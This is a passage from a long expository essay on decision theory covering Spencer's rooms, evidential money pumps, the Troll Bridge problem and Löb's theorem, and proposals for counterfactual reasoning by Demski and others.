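Schwarz first asked whether the predictor could foresee how an undecided agent would end up acting, and agreed that if he can, she has to switch. Schwarz suggested that his consistency results might not cover the case, because an undecided agent learns something when she finds out which box she has taken, but he still called it worrying. Treating one's later self as another person explains how a series of sensible choices can end badly, but not why it is sensible to pay for the exchange when the agent knows the box she gets will be empty.

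### Spencer's two rooms

Spencer agrees with Schwarz that an agent can be perfectly rational and still lose money over a series of choices. He sees Ahmed's case as a game between the agent's earlier and later selves, each of whom chooses well. His own objection to causal decision theory relies instead on his Guaranteed Principle, which says that a rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees some amount to one that forces a smaller amount. A decision "guarantees" an amount if the agent knows that one of her options would pay it, and "forces" an amount if she knows that every option would. Spencer bases the principle on the idea that a rational agent never strictly prefers to have fewer options.

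In Spencer's example, an agent can enter Room 1 and receive $35, or enter Room 2 and take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes. A reliable predictor has put $100 in one box if he expected her to take the other, or $50 in each if he expected her to take the envelope. She can guarantee herself $40 in Room 2 but can get only $35 in Room 1, so the principle favours Room 2.

A causal agent in Room 2 never takes the envelope. Whatever she believes about the predictor, the causal values of the two boxes add up to 100, so at least one is 50 or more. She takes a box and nearly always finds it empty. If she knows in advance that she will choose this way, she enters Room 1. Spencer thinks this is a reasonable precaution, but one a rational agent wouldn't need.

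The comparison with two players doesn't help here. If she thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, each plan for Room 2 has a causal value of at least 40, both when she picks a room and when she picks a box, so her two selves agree that all of these plans are better than Room 1. A defender could still reject the Guaranteed Principle, though Spencer argues that causal theorists have little reason to. An agent that meets the agreement requirement avoids the problem, because it values each box at about 0 and takes the envelope.

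### Is evidential decision theory any safer?

Demski defends evidential decision theory against the charge of inconsistency over time, but only for decisions in which payoffs depend on acts and not on policies. Picture the agent's possible observations and choices as a branching tree. Suppose that it reaches a particular choice point *h* with probability P(h). Looking ahead, the contribution to its expected utility from choosing *a* there is

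P(h) · E(U | h, Act = a).

When the agent reaches *h*, it ranks its acts by E(U | h, Act = a). P(h) is the same positive number for every act, so the earlier self ranks the acts the same way and never wants to bind the later self. This holds only if what the agent would do at *h* affects neither the chance of reaching *h* nor the payoffs on other branches.

Newcomb's problem meets this condition if the agent sees nothing before choosing. With the 99% reliable predictor, the evidential value of one-boxing is 990,000 both in advance and during the choice. A classical causal agent would pay up to 979,000 to bind itself to one-boxing if asked before the predictor examined it. Causal theorists can instead define consistency by whether the earlier self would want to change the later act while leaving the prediction as it was. The causal agent is consistent by that definition. Demski finds this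 less convincing, since the same agent would pay to commit itself.

When other branches do matter, evidential agents can do badly. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which a player sees the result of a fair coin toss and then publicly goes up or down. A demon who hasn't seen the coin then guesses how it landed. The demon has already predicted the player's whole strategy, including what the player would have done after the other result. The player's payoffs are:

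| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone goes up. After tails, an evidential player expects 44 from going down and 34 from going up. The 34 is the average of 40 and 28, because a player who always goes up tells the demon nothing about the coin, so the demon guesses at random. The evidential player therefore goes down after tails, which means that going up reveals heads. As a result, the evidential player earns only 40 after heads and averages 42 overall. A player who always goes up averages 127, and some causal theories, including Gallow's, recommend doing so.

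Going down gains the evidential player 10 after tails but costs it 180 after heads, so before the toss it would pay up to 85 to stop itself from going down. Demski's condition excludes this kind of reversal. Weatherson concludes that evidential decision theorists can't refute a rival by pointing out that it earns less in some problem, but not that evidential decision theory is false. If the 400 were less than 60, the evidential player would do better than the player who always goes up, though neither theory's advice would change.

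He also describes a game from Ian Wells in which evidential agents pay at the first stage to restrict their own choices at the second, while causal agents don't. Ahmed objected that the comparison was unfair because the two kinds of agent start with different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson answers that this is also true in Newcomb's problem, where a causal agent expects an empty box and an evidential agent expects a full one.

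Frank Arntzenius proposed a more direct money pump against evidential decision theory. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1, and a bet on the Yankees wins 1 or loses 2. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether the bet will win. In either case an evidential agent prefers to bet on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them wins more and a losing bet loses less. The agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 per game. Someone who ignored the predictor and always bet on the Yankees would gain an average of 0.7 per game.

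Ahmed replies that the overall record stops being relevant once the agent has heard the prediction, just as the average health of people who visit doctors is irrelevant to someone who already feels faint. This explains why each bet is reasonable when the agent makes it. But before hearing the prediction, the agent would still pay not to hear it. Demski's condition excludes this case too, because the agent's response to hearing "you will lose" affects how often it hears that prediction.

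Evidential agents can also face sure losses. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book Against Sleeping Beauties who are Evidential Decision Theorists* gives an example based on the Sleeping Beauty puzzle about memory loss. Korzukhin's *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* cites another example, by Briggs, in which the evidential agents wake and give the coin a one-third chance of having landed heads. Sleeping Beauty can't tell her awakenings apart, so her choice at one is evidence about her choice at the other, and she can't consider each choice point separately as Demski's tree argument does. An agent whose counterfactual values equal its evidential values ranks its acts exactly as an evidential agent does, so agreement doesn't protect it from these losses.

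## If the values must agree, why keep counterfactuals at all?

If an agent's causal and evidential expected values must agree, it could seemingly drop counterfactuals and use its conditional expectations directly. Demski's main reason against this is Troll Bridge, a problem from the researcher Sam Eisenstat. In this problem, two agents can both meet the agreement requirement, yet one earns 10 and the other earns nothing because they arrived at their values differently.

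### The troll's rule

Demski tells the story in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Eisenstat. An agent can cross a river by a bridge, which is worth 10, or through the stream, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it, which is worth −10, if and only if the agent crosses the bridge "for a dumb reason".

In the simplest version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for proving facts about whole numbers. The system can also describe programs, including the agent's own. The dumb reason for crossing is an inconsistency in the system. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so an agent relying on one could find a proof that any act was best. The troll therefore blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Hardly any mathematician thinks it is inconsistent, so the bridge looks safe.

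The agent searches for proofs of the form "if I do *a*, my utility will be *x*" and does the act with the highest utility it can prove. If it finds no useful proof, it stays off the bridge. With these payoffs, it crosses if it can prove in arithmetic that crossing earns 10, and otherwise stays off. Demski points out that this design copes with the five-and-ten problem, so it isn't an obviously weak one.

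### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, which produced the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, also limits what a system like Peano arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. The system proves "if X has a proof in the system, then X is true" only for statements X that it also proves, not for every statement as we might expect.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L has a proof, then X is true." Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that L has one. Together with L, this gives a proof of X. We assume the system has already proved "if X has a proof, then X is true", so X is true. So if L has a proof, X is true, which is L itself. The system can carry out this reasoning too, so it has proved L. It can then prove that L has a proof, and X follows.

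Let X be "0 = 1". If a system could prove its own consistency, it could prove that "0 = 1" has no proof. It could then prove "if '0 = 1' has a proof, then 0 = 1", because a conditional with a false premise is true. By Löb's theorem, it would also prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, a result that the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* proves in a different way. An agent that acts only on proofs therefore cannot prove that the troll will leave it alone.

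### The proof that the bridge will explode

Let X be the statement "If the agent crosses, its utility is −10." Arithmetic can carry out each of the following steps:

1. Suppose that X has a proof and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if arithmetic proves that crossing earns 10. So arithmetic proves both that crossing earns −10 and that crossing earns 10. It follows that arithmetic proves the agent doesn't cross.
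3. Arithmetic can also check that the agent will find the proof it needs in order to cross. So arithmetic proves that the agent does cross.
4. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. The agent's utility is −10.
5. So if X has a proof, X is true.

By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves X. The agent finds this proof and an easy proof that staying off the bridge earns 0, so it stays off.

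X is true, but only because the agent never crosses. Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would explode, when it should at most be unsure. The agent also reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing. Demski doesn't blame it for staying off the bridge, since it can't weigh risks and can't prove that the bridge is safe.

Eisenstat presented the problem earlier, without the troll, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. He was replying to Garrabrant's conjecture that, roughly, an act would really lead to whatever arithmetic can prove follows from it, if the opposite is harder to prove. Eisenstat places the error in the second step, which reasons from the act back to the proof search that caused it. That step is logically valid, but in a causal graph we would first cut the arrow from the search to the act.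 He adds that nobody had yet found a good equivalent of this cut for logical reasoning.

Preferring short proofs doesn't help either, because the shortest proof is the wrong one to trust. If the agent can search only for proofs up to length *n*, the proof that crossing turns out badly stays short, growing only with the logarithm of *n*. Any proof that crossing turns out well must be longer than *n*, because otherwise the agent would find it and cross.

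### Why probabilities don't help

An agent that can weigh risks should do better. Suppose an evidential agent gives probability one to everything provable in arithmetic, and probability zero only to what is refutable in it. The agent follows a probabilistic chicken rule: it does any act it gives probability zero. Otherwise it does the act with the higher evidential value, and it stays off the bridge if the two are tied. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

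Let X be the same statement as before, and suppose again that X has a proof and the agent crosses. If the agent had given crossing any positive probability, it would have valued crossing at −10 and staying off at 0, so it would have stayed off. It must therefore have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if X has a proof, X is true, and by Löb's theorem X has a proof. The agent's evidential value for crossing is therefore −10, so it stays off.

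The agent's confidence in its own logic makes no difference to its decision. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.1% chance that its logic is inconsistent. A sensible gambler in its position would value crossing at 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98. But the proof of X rules out every case in which the agent crosses and the bridge holds. The agent can therefore cross only in the 0.1% of cases where its logic is inconsistent, so its expected value conditional on crossing is −10. Demski notes that it would stay off even if being blown up meant losing only a millionth of a unit.

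Small changes to the agent don't help. If it crosses when the two values are tied, the proof still works against a troll that also punishes crossing in a tie. The proof also applies to an agent that doesn't know every logical truth, as long as it believes the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. Exploration fails too, because crossing at random is also crossing for a dumb reason, which the troll can punish. Demski claims, without giving a proof, that an exploring agent based on logical induction could cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop.

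Probabilities do help in a related problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) is about when an agent would keep its own properties over time. Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for agents that had to prove their actions would meet some standard, but Stuart Armstrong noticed that it doesn't stop agents that reason with probabilities. The theorem still stops the probabilistic agent at the bridge because that agent gives probability one to whatever it can prove.

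A troll can also keep a reinforcement-learning agent from crossing, even though the agent learns from rewards and doesn't use proofs. If the troll punishes exploration, the agent may never learn to cross. But if the agent starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, it will cross every time, and its experience will confirm that expectation. Demski doesn't count this as a real Troll Bridge, because the outcome depends on the agent's starting beliefs. The troll could also punish any crossing that the agent can't justify by a record of safe crossings. Then no agent could build up such a record, and we could hardly blame one for staying away. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski therefore counts a problem as a real Troll Bridge only if the agent fails whatever its starting beliefs, even though it had some way to cross safely.

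### Is the agent wrong to stay off?

A commenter on Demski's post thought the proof-based agent was being sensible, because if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That would mean it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent can do, so the bridge would explode.

Demski accepted the paraphrase but not the conclusion. He compared the agent to a chess player considering a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. She thinks that only poor players throw away their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so she shouldn't do it. She may reasonably start out suspicious of queen sacrifices. But she shouldn't assume that she will play badly after this one merely because she made it, since that reasoning is circular in the same way as a spurious counterfactual.

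Another commenter suggested that the agent's conclusion is correct for a bystander who knows the agent's program. If the bystander sees the agent step onto the bridge, they should expect an explosion, since this agent crosses only if its logic has failed. The agent's mistake is to use the bystander's inference to decide what to do. Demski agreed, but he was less sure about the proof-based agent than about the probabilistic one. The proof-based agent can't prove the bridge is safe, which gives it a reason to stay off that doesn't depend on the circular argument. The probabilistic agent can take a small risk for a large reward, so it stays off only because of the circular argument.

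The chicken rule is hard to give up, though, because it blocks the much more common spurious proofs of the five-and-ten kind. Demski considered the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard and that agents will always be vulnerable to this kind of reasoning.

He also calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". An inconsistency would make the agent cross and would also make the bridge explode, just as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. He wants the smoker's counterfactual value to match her evidential value of −64, yet he objects when the agent at the bridge relies on its evidential value of −10. The cases differ because the smoker can't change the cancer rate among people like her by calculating differently. At the bridge, crossing is a sign of broken logic only because the agent decides by its conditional expectations. If it decided in another way, crossing might not be a sign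 of anything.

### Setting the counterfactual values separately

Demski's solution is an agent that decides using counterfactual values it doesn't calculate from its conditional probabilities. As a proof of concept, suppose its counterfactual value is 10 for crossing and 0 for staying off, and it does the act with the higher value. It has no chicken rule, because an act can have a counterfactual value even if its probability is zero. It still gives probability one to everything arithmetic proves.

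We can now try to repeat the proof. Suppose that X has a proof and the agent crosses. The previous agent could only have crossed because of the chicken rule, but this one crosses because 10 is more than 0. That is a good reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone, and we can no longer conclude that the agent's utility is −10. We therefore can't show that a proof of X would make X true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The agent crosses and earns 10.

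Since the agent can work all this out, its evidential value for crossing is also 10, and the bookmaker can't exploit it. Its two values would differ only if X had a proof:

| Situation | cdt(cross) | edt(cross) | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| X has no proof (the actual situation) | 10 | 10 | crosses |
| X has a proof (the supposition in the argument) | 10 | −10 | crosses |

The agent will never face the situation in the second row unless arithmetic is inconsistent, because it is also provable in arithmetic that this agent crosses and earns 10. But the second row prevents Löb's theorem from applying. An agent that copied its counterfactual values from its conditional expectations would have −10 in both columns of that row and would not cross. The proof would then go through, and the supposition would become the actual situation. Copying always makes the two values agree, but here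 they would agree on the wrong number.

The agreement requirement doesn't determine which agent is better. For one agent, the causal and evidential expected values of crossing are both −10, so it doesn't cross. For the other, both are 10, so it crosses. The bookmaker can't exploit either agent, and each is right about what its own crossing would indicate. The reason to prefer the second agent is that it ends up with 10 more.

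The value of 10 is exactly right only for the troll that punishes the chicken rule. The troll in the first version blows up the bridge whenever arithmetic is inconsistent, however good the agent's reasons for crossing. If the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of inconsistency, its evidential value for crossing is 9.98, and its counterfactual value should be the same. It still crosses, despite the risk.

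One worry is that an agent built like this will ignore warnings. If the bridge were rotten, the agent should heed a proof that crossing would end badly, but with its counterfactual value stuck at 10 it would cross anyway. Demski wants the agent to learn the values from what happens when it acts, rather than have them set by hand. The learning rules would bring the two values together without forcing the counterfactual value to follow every proof. When a commenter objected that the agent might have to use a counterfactual it had proved wrong, Demski replied that this was the sacrifice he was making. He thinks any theory will fail at the bridge if it requires the expected results of an act to follow from what the agent can prove about that act.

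In his essay, Demski called the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled", provided that the mathematics worked out, but said he hadn't yet constructed a solution to Troll Bridge. In a later discussion, *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct*, a participant asked the AI model Claude to survey researchers' opinions. Claude's table lists Demski among those who consider decision theory unsolved and quotes him as saying that there may be no "correct" counterfactuals. An AI-generated table is weak evidence of his current opinion, but the quotation fits the essay, where Demski allows that rational agents may have different counterfactuals, much as they may have different prior probabilities.

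### Trolls that adapt

If keeping counterfactual values separate from evidential ones gets the agent across, the troll might start punishing agents for doing so. Suppose he blows up the bridge whenever the agent's two values differ. If X had a proof, the agent with fixed values would value crossing at 10 by its counterfactuals and at −10 by its conditional expectations. It would cross, and the troll would blow up the bridge because the values differ. A proof of X would again make X true, so X has a proof. The values therefore do differ, and the agent crosses and loses 10, which is worse than staying off.

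Demski answers that this troll punishes every agent that decides differently from an evidential agent, and evidential agents don't cross. No agent can then cross safely, so staying off the bridge is no longer a mistake. This is true of agents that believe every proof they find, but an agent that trusted proofs less could keep both values at 10 even if it found a proof of X, and this troll would let it cross. Demski's reply therefore depends on his condition that a solution must work for agents that fully respect logic.

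A commenter on the essay suggested a subtler troll for an agent that derives its counterfactuals in a formal system separate from arithmetic. The troll could blow up the bridge whenever that system is inconsistent. If the system resembles arithmetic closely enough, we can repeat the original proof inside it, and the agent doesn't cross. The commenter thought counterfactual suppositions should obey the ordinary rules of inference, which would make the resemblance hard to avoid.

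Demski called this a serious concern. He argues that counterfactuals should obey so few rules that the proof can't begin, but he conceded that an agent with the wrong starting beliefs might still refuse to cross. He said he was making his definition of rationality broad enough to permit crossing, and hadn't shown that refusing to cross is irrational. This is a weaker result than a theory under which every rational agent crosses the bridge.

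### Believing proofs less firmly

The other way to break the argument is to change the agent's beliefs instead of its counterfactuals. Löb's theorem applies to the evidential agent only because the agent would believe a proof that crossing is bad, and would then cross only for a dumb reason. If the agent might not believe the proof, it might cross for a good reason, and the argument fails.

*Passing Troll Bridge* tries this with logical induction. Crossing safely is worth 1, staying off the bridge is worth 0.5, and being blown up is worth 0. The troll punishes only exploration. The post finds that an agent that assigns probability one to a claim as soon as it sees a proof probably learns to stay off the bridge. Standard logical induction may do so too. Its traders have limited budgets, but a bet on a proven claim can't lose, so a trader can make that bet as large as it likes. Once a proof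 appears, these bets outweigh all the others, and the agent comes to believe the proven claim. The post claims only that this appears to allow failure, whereas Demski claims that the agent eventually stops crossing.

The proposed repair limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell in a day, even when the claim is already proven. The designer then adds a wealthy trader called the enforcer. Whenever shares in the claim that crossing will succeed cost less than 51 cents, the enforcer buys them, and by the time the price has fallen to 50.5 cents, it is spending all its money. As long as the enforcer stays rich enough, the expected value of crossing stays above 0.505, and the agent crosses. Traders who bet against the enforcer have to sell it shares for at most 51 cents, and the shares nearly always pay a dollar. These traders therefore lose money on average and should run out of it before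 the enforcer does.

This argument has several gaps. It assumes that news of safe crossings reaches the market at least as fast as news of explosions. It also relies on a conjecture that a much richer gambler with favourable odds will almost certainly stay ahead of a poorer one. The modified market no longer meets the logical induction criterion, because some fast traders could exploit its delay in accepting proven claims, though according to the post every theorem in the original paper still holds. The enforcer was included only because someone already knew that the agent ought to cross.

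Demski finds the approach interesting but unprincipled. An agent that is slow to believe proofs offers free money to anyone who believes them sooner, which is a general reason to make it respect logic more strictly. But doing so makes its decisions at the bridge worse, and he knows of no principle about belief that would justify making an exception in this one case. *Passing Troll Bridge* calls its own proposal a "custom-designed and horribly hacky solution" and predicts that the true solution will somehow do without exploration. An agent with separate counterfactual values does without exploration, at least in the sense that nothing forces it to try every act.

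## What other rules must counterfactuals obey?

The agent that crossed the bridge safely had a counterfactual value of 10 because its designer picked that number, and the designer could just as well have picked −10 or a million. If an agent doesn't calculate its counterfactual values from its conditional probabilities, something else has to limit what it may believe about its acts. The agent can't use the agreement requirement to calculate those values, because an agent that adopts each conditional expectation as its counterfactual value is copying again, and it doesn't cross the bridge. Demski therefore wants rules that are looser than copying but still make the two values agree.

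### Rules without right answers

Eisenstat saw Troll Bridge as an argument for broad causal decision theory. Demski recalls in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that he resisted this for a long time because he doubted that anyone could say what the correct logical counterfactuals were. He gradually realised that Eisenstat didn't think anyone needed to specify them.

Demski compares counterfactuals with probabilities. Two people looking at the same sky can rationally give rain probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, but each must give the remaining probability to no rain. Mathematicians could state that rule without first deciding what everyone should believe about the weather. According to the subjective theory of counterfactuals, rational agents may also disagree about what would happen if they acted differently. The theorist's job is to find the few coherence rules that separate rational counterfactual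 beliefs from irrational ones.

Demski distinguishes this from what he calls the inferential theory, which says that an agent should work out the consequences of an act exactly as it would work out the consequences of new information. A Bayesian would condition on the act, and an agent that reasons by proof would add the act to its axioms. Demski reads Jessica Taylor's "counterfactual nonrealism" as combining the two theories. He keeps them apart because he thinks the inferential theory is probably wrong. An agent that has proved that crossing the bridge ends badly, and adds "I cross" to its axioms, must conclude that things end badly, so it doesn't cross.

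### The minimal rule

C(A|B) means "if B were so, A would be so". The weakest rule Demski considers is that C(A|B) and B together imply A. For example, if someone believes that pressing a switch would turn on a light, but she presses it and the light stays off, her belief was false. If she never presses it, the rule doesn't limit what she may believe about what pressing it would do.

Demski calls the theory built on this rule permissive causal decision theory. It may include further rules, as long as they still let an agent rationally take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent always takes the act with the highest counterfactual value, with no chicken rule and no forced exploration. It tries an act that looks worse in the short term only if what it might learn makes up for the short-term loss. Demski thinks this theory is wrong because his bookmaker can exploit agents that follow it.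 He sets it out carefully because many people still believe some version of it.

We could also add more rules from ordinary logic, such as requiring exactly one of C(A|B) and C(not A|B) to be true, so that the probabilities of an act's possible results add up to one. Demski is wary of adding many such rules. If counterfactuals obeyed all of ordinary logic, an agent that knew it wouldn't do B could again derive any result of doing B.

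### What changes when the agent learns its act

Gibbard and Harper used almost the same rule in 1978. They accepted the minimal rule, under its usual name of modus ponens, and added that either C(A|B) or C(not A|B) is always true. It follows that whenever B is true, C(A|B) is true if and only if A is. So

P(C(A|B) | B) = P(C(A|B) and B) / P(B) = P(A and B) / P(B) = P(A|B).

Conditional on doing B, an agent's probability for the counterfactual C(A|B) equals its ordinary conditional probability P(A|B). But a causal decision theorist evaluates B using P(C(A|B)), which isn't conditional on B. In the smoking lesion example, an agent who knows nothing of her urges gives "if I smoked, I would get cancer" a probability of 0.5, but 0.74 given that she smokes. She obeys both of Gibbard and Harper's rules, which don't require these two probabilities to be equal.

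We can therefore restate the agreement requirement. It adds to these rules that an agent's act should be no evidence about what the act would lead to, so P(C(A|B)) should equal P(C(A|B) | B). (This restatement is an inference from the formula and not Demski's own wording. It is also slightly stronger than his requirement, because two expected values can match by luck even when the underlying probabilities don't.)

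In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco uses the formula against a compromise that the philosopher Andy Egan proposed in 2007. In Egan's example, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator. She is fairly confident that she has good aim and doubts that she will shoot. She knows that a brain lesion gives people murderous tendencies and makes them miss. She assigns a high probability to "if I shot, I would hit him", but its probability conditional on her shooting is low, because shooting is a sign of the lesion. Egan thought she should use the low probability and not shoot, but he agreed with causal decision theorists about taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

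Under Gibbard and Harper's rules, these two judgments are incompatible. Egan's figure is P(C(A|B) | B), which equals P(A|B), so an agent who uses it everywhere follows evidential decision theory and takes one box. Egan wanted causal decision theorists to anticipate what they will believe about causes after they act, but as Fusco points out, doing so cancels the effect of putting causal information into the theory.

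One could try to avoid this conclusion by rejecting Gibbard and Harper's second rule. If I don't toss a fair coin, it seems odd to insist that either "it would have landed heads" or "it would have landed tails" must be true. David Lewis rejected the rule for this reason and had agents consider what *chance* of heads an act would produce. But Fusco shows that the formula still holds under this change, because an act that produces one set of chances can't also produce another.

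Fusco prefers to deny that agents should update counterfactual beliefs by conditioning when they learn what they have done. On this view, if an agent is certain that an act would give some outcome a chance of 0.1, and then does the act, she should give the outcome a probability of 0.1, even if conditioning would give a different number. This would let causal decision theorists answer Egan, but it seems to work badly in Newcomb's problem, which Fusco doesn't test it on. An undecided classical agent who took one box would still think the opaque box was only 50% likely to be full, although 99% of people who take one box find a million in it.

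### Why experience doesn't correct the physical hypothesis

The minimal rule lets an agent test its counterfactuals by acting, so one might hope that an agent with bad counterfactuals would eventually abandon them. Demski uses a repeated Newcomb problem to show how this can fail. In every round, the small box holds $1, and the large box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent considers two hypotheses about what each act would pay in the current round. The physical hypothesis is

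C(U | one box) = 10 · P(one box)

C(U | both boxes) = 1 + 10 · P(one box),

and the logical hypothesis says that one box would pay 10 and both would pay 1.

If the agent is sure to take both boxes, both hypotheses predict that it will get 1, and it learns nothing about which is right. Their predictions differ only when the agent can't tell what it will do, because the two acts look about equally good once it counts the value of what it might learn. If it is evenly split, the physical hypothesis predicts 5 for one box and 6 for both. The round then pays 10 if the agent takes one box and 1 if it takes both, as the logical hypothesis predicted. It seems the agent should start to favour the logical hypothesis.

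Demski tried to show that it would but couldn't. He assumes the agent forms its beliefs by logical induction, so that a hypothesis gains influence when the traders who bet on it make money. The traders buy and sell shares in what each act would pay. Suppose traders who believe the physical hypothesis have most of the money and so set the prices. The agent takes one box and receives 10. By the minimal rule, the one-box share must now be worth 10. But the agent has also learned that the large box was full, so the physical traders infer that taking both would have paid 11, and the two-box share rises to 11. Because the agent didn't take both boxes, no observation can show what that would have paid in this round and bring the price down.

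Suppose a logical trader buys a one-box share at 5, expecting 10, and sells a two-box share at 6, expecting 1. The next table compares her results with what they would be if each bet were conditional. The parties to a conditional bet cancel it and return the money if the agent doesn't do the act it concerns.

| Kind of bet | What the agent does | Result on one-box share | Result on two-box share | Total |
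|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting share | takes one box | +5 (worth 10) | −5 (worth 11) | 0 |
| Lasting share | takes both | −5 (worth 0) | +5 (worth 1) | 0 |
| Conditional bet | takes one box | +5 | 0 (cancelled) | +5 |
| Conditional bet | takes both | 0 (cancelled) | +5 | +5 |

Demski suspected that the logical trader would lose the money she bet on the act the agent didn't take, but left open whether she would lose overall or break even. With equal bets she breaks even. Before and after each round, the physical traders price taking both boxes at exactly 1 more than taking one, so a trader who buys one share and sells the other can't gain from their prices. With conditional bets she would win 5 every time, until the prices reached 10 and 1.

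A commenter questioned whether the price of taking both boxes would jump to 11. If the physical traders won't sell that share cheaply and the logical traders won't pay much for it, any price between their two limits could be the market price, and it might not move. The logical traders would then profit from the act the agent did take. Demski said it would be great if this were right, but thought the price would move, because the physical traders change their estimate when they see what the agent did. The two didn't settle the question, though the commenter later concluded that the answer depends on how sharply each trader's buying and selling respond to price, and was troubled that an agent's beliefs might depend on such a detail.

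Eisenstat at one point defended the physical hypothesis as a reasonable belief for this agent. The agent takes one box only as an experiment, since it thinks taking both would pay 1 more. It may therefore suspect that the predictor fills the large box to reward experimenting and would leave it empty if the agent took one box for its own sake. The agent can't test this suspicion, because any test would itself be an experiment. Demski agrees that nobody could learn the truth here. But he doesn't think this justifies a way of learning that never lets evidence overturn the physical hypothesis, since an agent should be able to learn simply by trying that $10 is better than $5. Eisenstat eventually accepted Demski's betting argument and therefore the need for stricter rules.

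### Stricter rules and refundable contracts

Demski proposes restrictive counterfactual decision theory, which keeps the minimal rule and adds enough others to make an agent's counterfactual values and conditional expectations converge as it gets good feedback. The additional rules mustn't force the two to be equal at all times. In particular, they mustn't let the agent infer C(A|B) from a proof that B implies A, or it will use Löb's theorem to conclude that it shouldn't cross the bridge. Demski doesn't know what the rules should be. One possibility is to find further axioms for C(A|B) that favour the logical hypothesis in the repeated Newcomb problem. The other is to base the agent's decisions on the prices of conditional bets, which already favour that hypothesis.

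Standard conditional bets are unsuitable because proofs can change their prices. Suppose a trader wants to bet 30 cents to receive $1 if A is true, with her money back if B is false. She can make this bet from two tickets, one that pays $1 if A and B are both true and another that pays 30 cents if B is false. If P(A|B) is 0.3, the two tickets together cost 30 cents. But if someone proves that B implies not A, the first ticket immediately becomes worthless and P(A|B) falls to zero, even if nobody has ever seen B happen.

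Demski suggests selling the two tickets only as a bundle, which he calls a conditional contract. A trader who has seen the proof can still bet against A by selling the bundle for 30 cents, but she can't profit from the proof alone. If B is false, she has to return the 30 cents. If B happens and A is true, she owes $1. She profits only if B actually happens and A is false.

At the bridge, a trader who bets on a proof that crossing ends badly would therefore make money only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up. If the agent keeps crossing safely, such traders keep losing, and the contract price for a bad crossing can stay low despite the proof. The agent decides by these prices, so it would cross because crossing looked good, and the troll has no reason to blow up the bridge.

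Demski admits that the bundle sounds like a "huge hack". It means giving up the formula P(A|B) = P(A and B)/P(B) as a guide to action. Some philosophers don't define conditional probability by that formula, but as far as Demski knows they all accept it when P(B) is positive. His contracts could depart from it even then. They probably also need the chicken rule, because if the agent is certain never to do an act, the seller always refunds contracts on it and their price is meaningless.

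The contracts may also bring the bookmaker back. Before the choice, the certificate he sells to the agent is an ordinary bet on what happens if the agent does *a*, and its price depends on the probabilities of the act and each outcome occurring together. If the contract prices for an act with positive probability settled at different values from the ordinary conditional expectations, an agent that decided by the contract prices would sell the certificate back at a loss. So the two would have to match in every situation the agent actually faces and differ only in hypothetical ones. (Demski asks for this of counterfactuals in general. That his bookmaker could exploit badly priced contracts is an inference from the betting argument.)

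None of this is yet a working theory. Demski hasn't given a full set of axioms for either the permissive or the restrictive version, proved that the physical hypothesis survives in the repeated Newcomb problem, or defined the bundled contract within logical induction. He, Garrabrant and Eisenstat thought that someone had once worked out something similar, but they couldn't quickly reconstruct it, and Demski suspects that it responded to proofs anyway. The commenter who questioned the share prices also complained that Demski had listed conditions that counterfactual reasoning must meet without saying how an agent would do the reasoning.

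### Stalnaker's thesis and Lewis's proof

The minimal rule treats C(A|B) as a claim that can be true or false and can form part of a longer sentence, while a conditional contract only supplies a number. Another commenter asked Demski which he had in mind, and suggested the number was better. Philosophers often say that C(A|B) is true if A holds in the nearest possible world where B does. The commenter thought this picked a single world too early, and would rather ask how often A holds across all the nearby worlds where B does.

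Demski replied that he hadn't been distinguishing them strictly, partly because he was fond of Stalnaker's thesis. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed around 1970 that the probability of an ordinary "if" sentence is a conditional probability:

P(if B, A) = P(A|B).

If I draw a card from a full pack, my probability for "if it's red, it's a heart" seems to be one half, which is the probability of a heart given a red card. Boylan and Mandelkern, in *Triviality and Tenability*, restrict the thesis to cases where P(B) is above zero, and mention that one could treat it as an additional rule of rationality, like the rule that the probabilities of exclusive claims add up. It would then be the same kind of rule that Demski is looking for. If something similar were true of counterfactuals, he could switch freely between treating C(A|B) as a claim and treating it as a number.

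In 1976 Lewis proved that the thesis can't hold for one fixed meaning of "if" throughout an agent's changes of belief. According to *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals*, the proof has two main assumptions, Stalnaker's thesis itself and the standard rule for learning, by which an agent that learns E replaces each probability P(X) with P(X|E). Let X be the claim "if B, A", and suppose that A and not-A are both possible given B. X must be true either along with A or along with not-A, so

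P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A).

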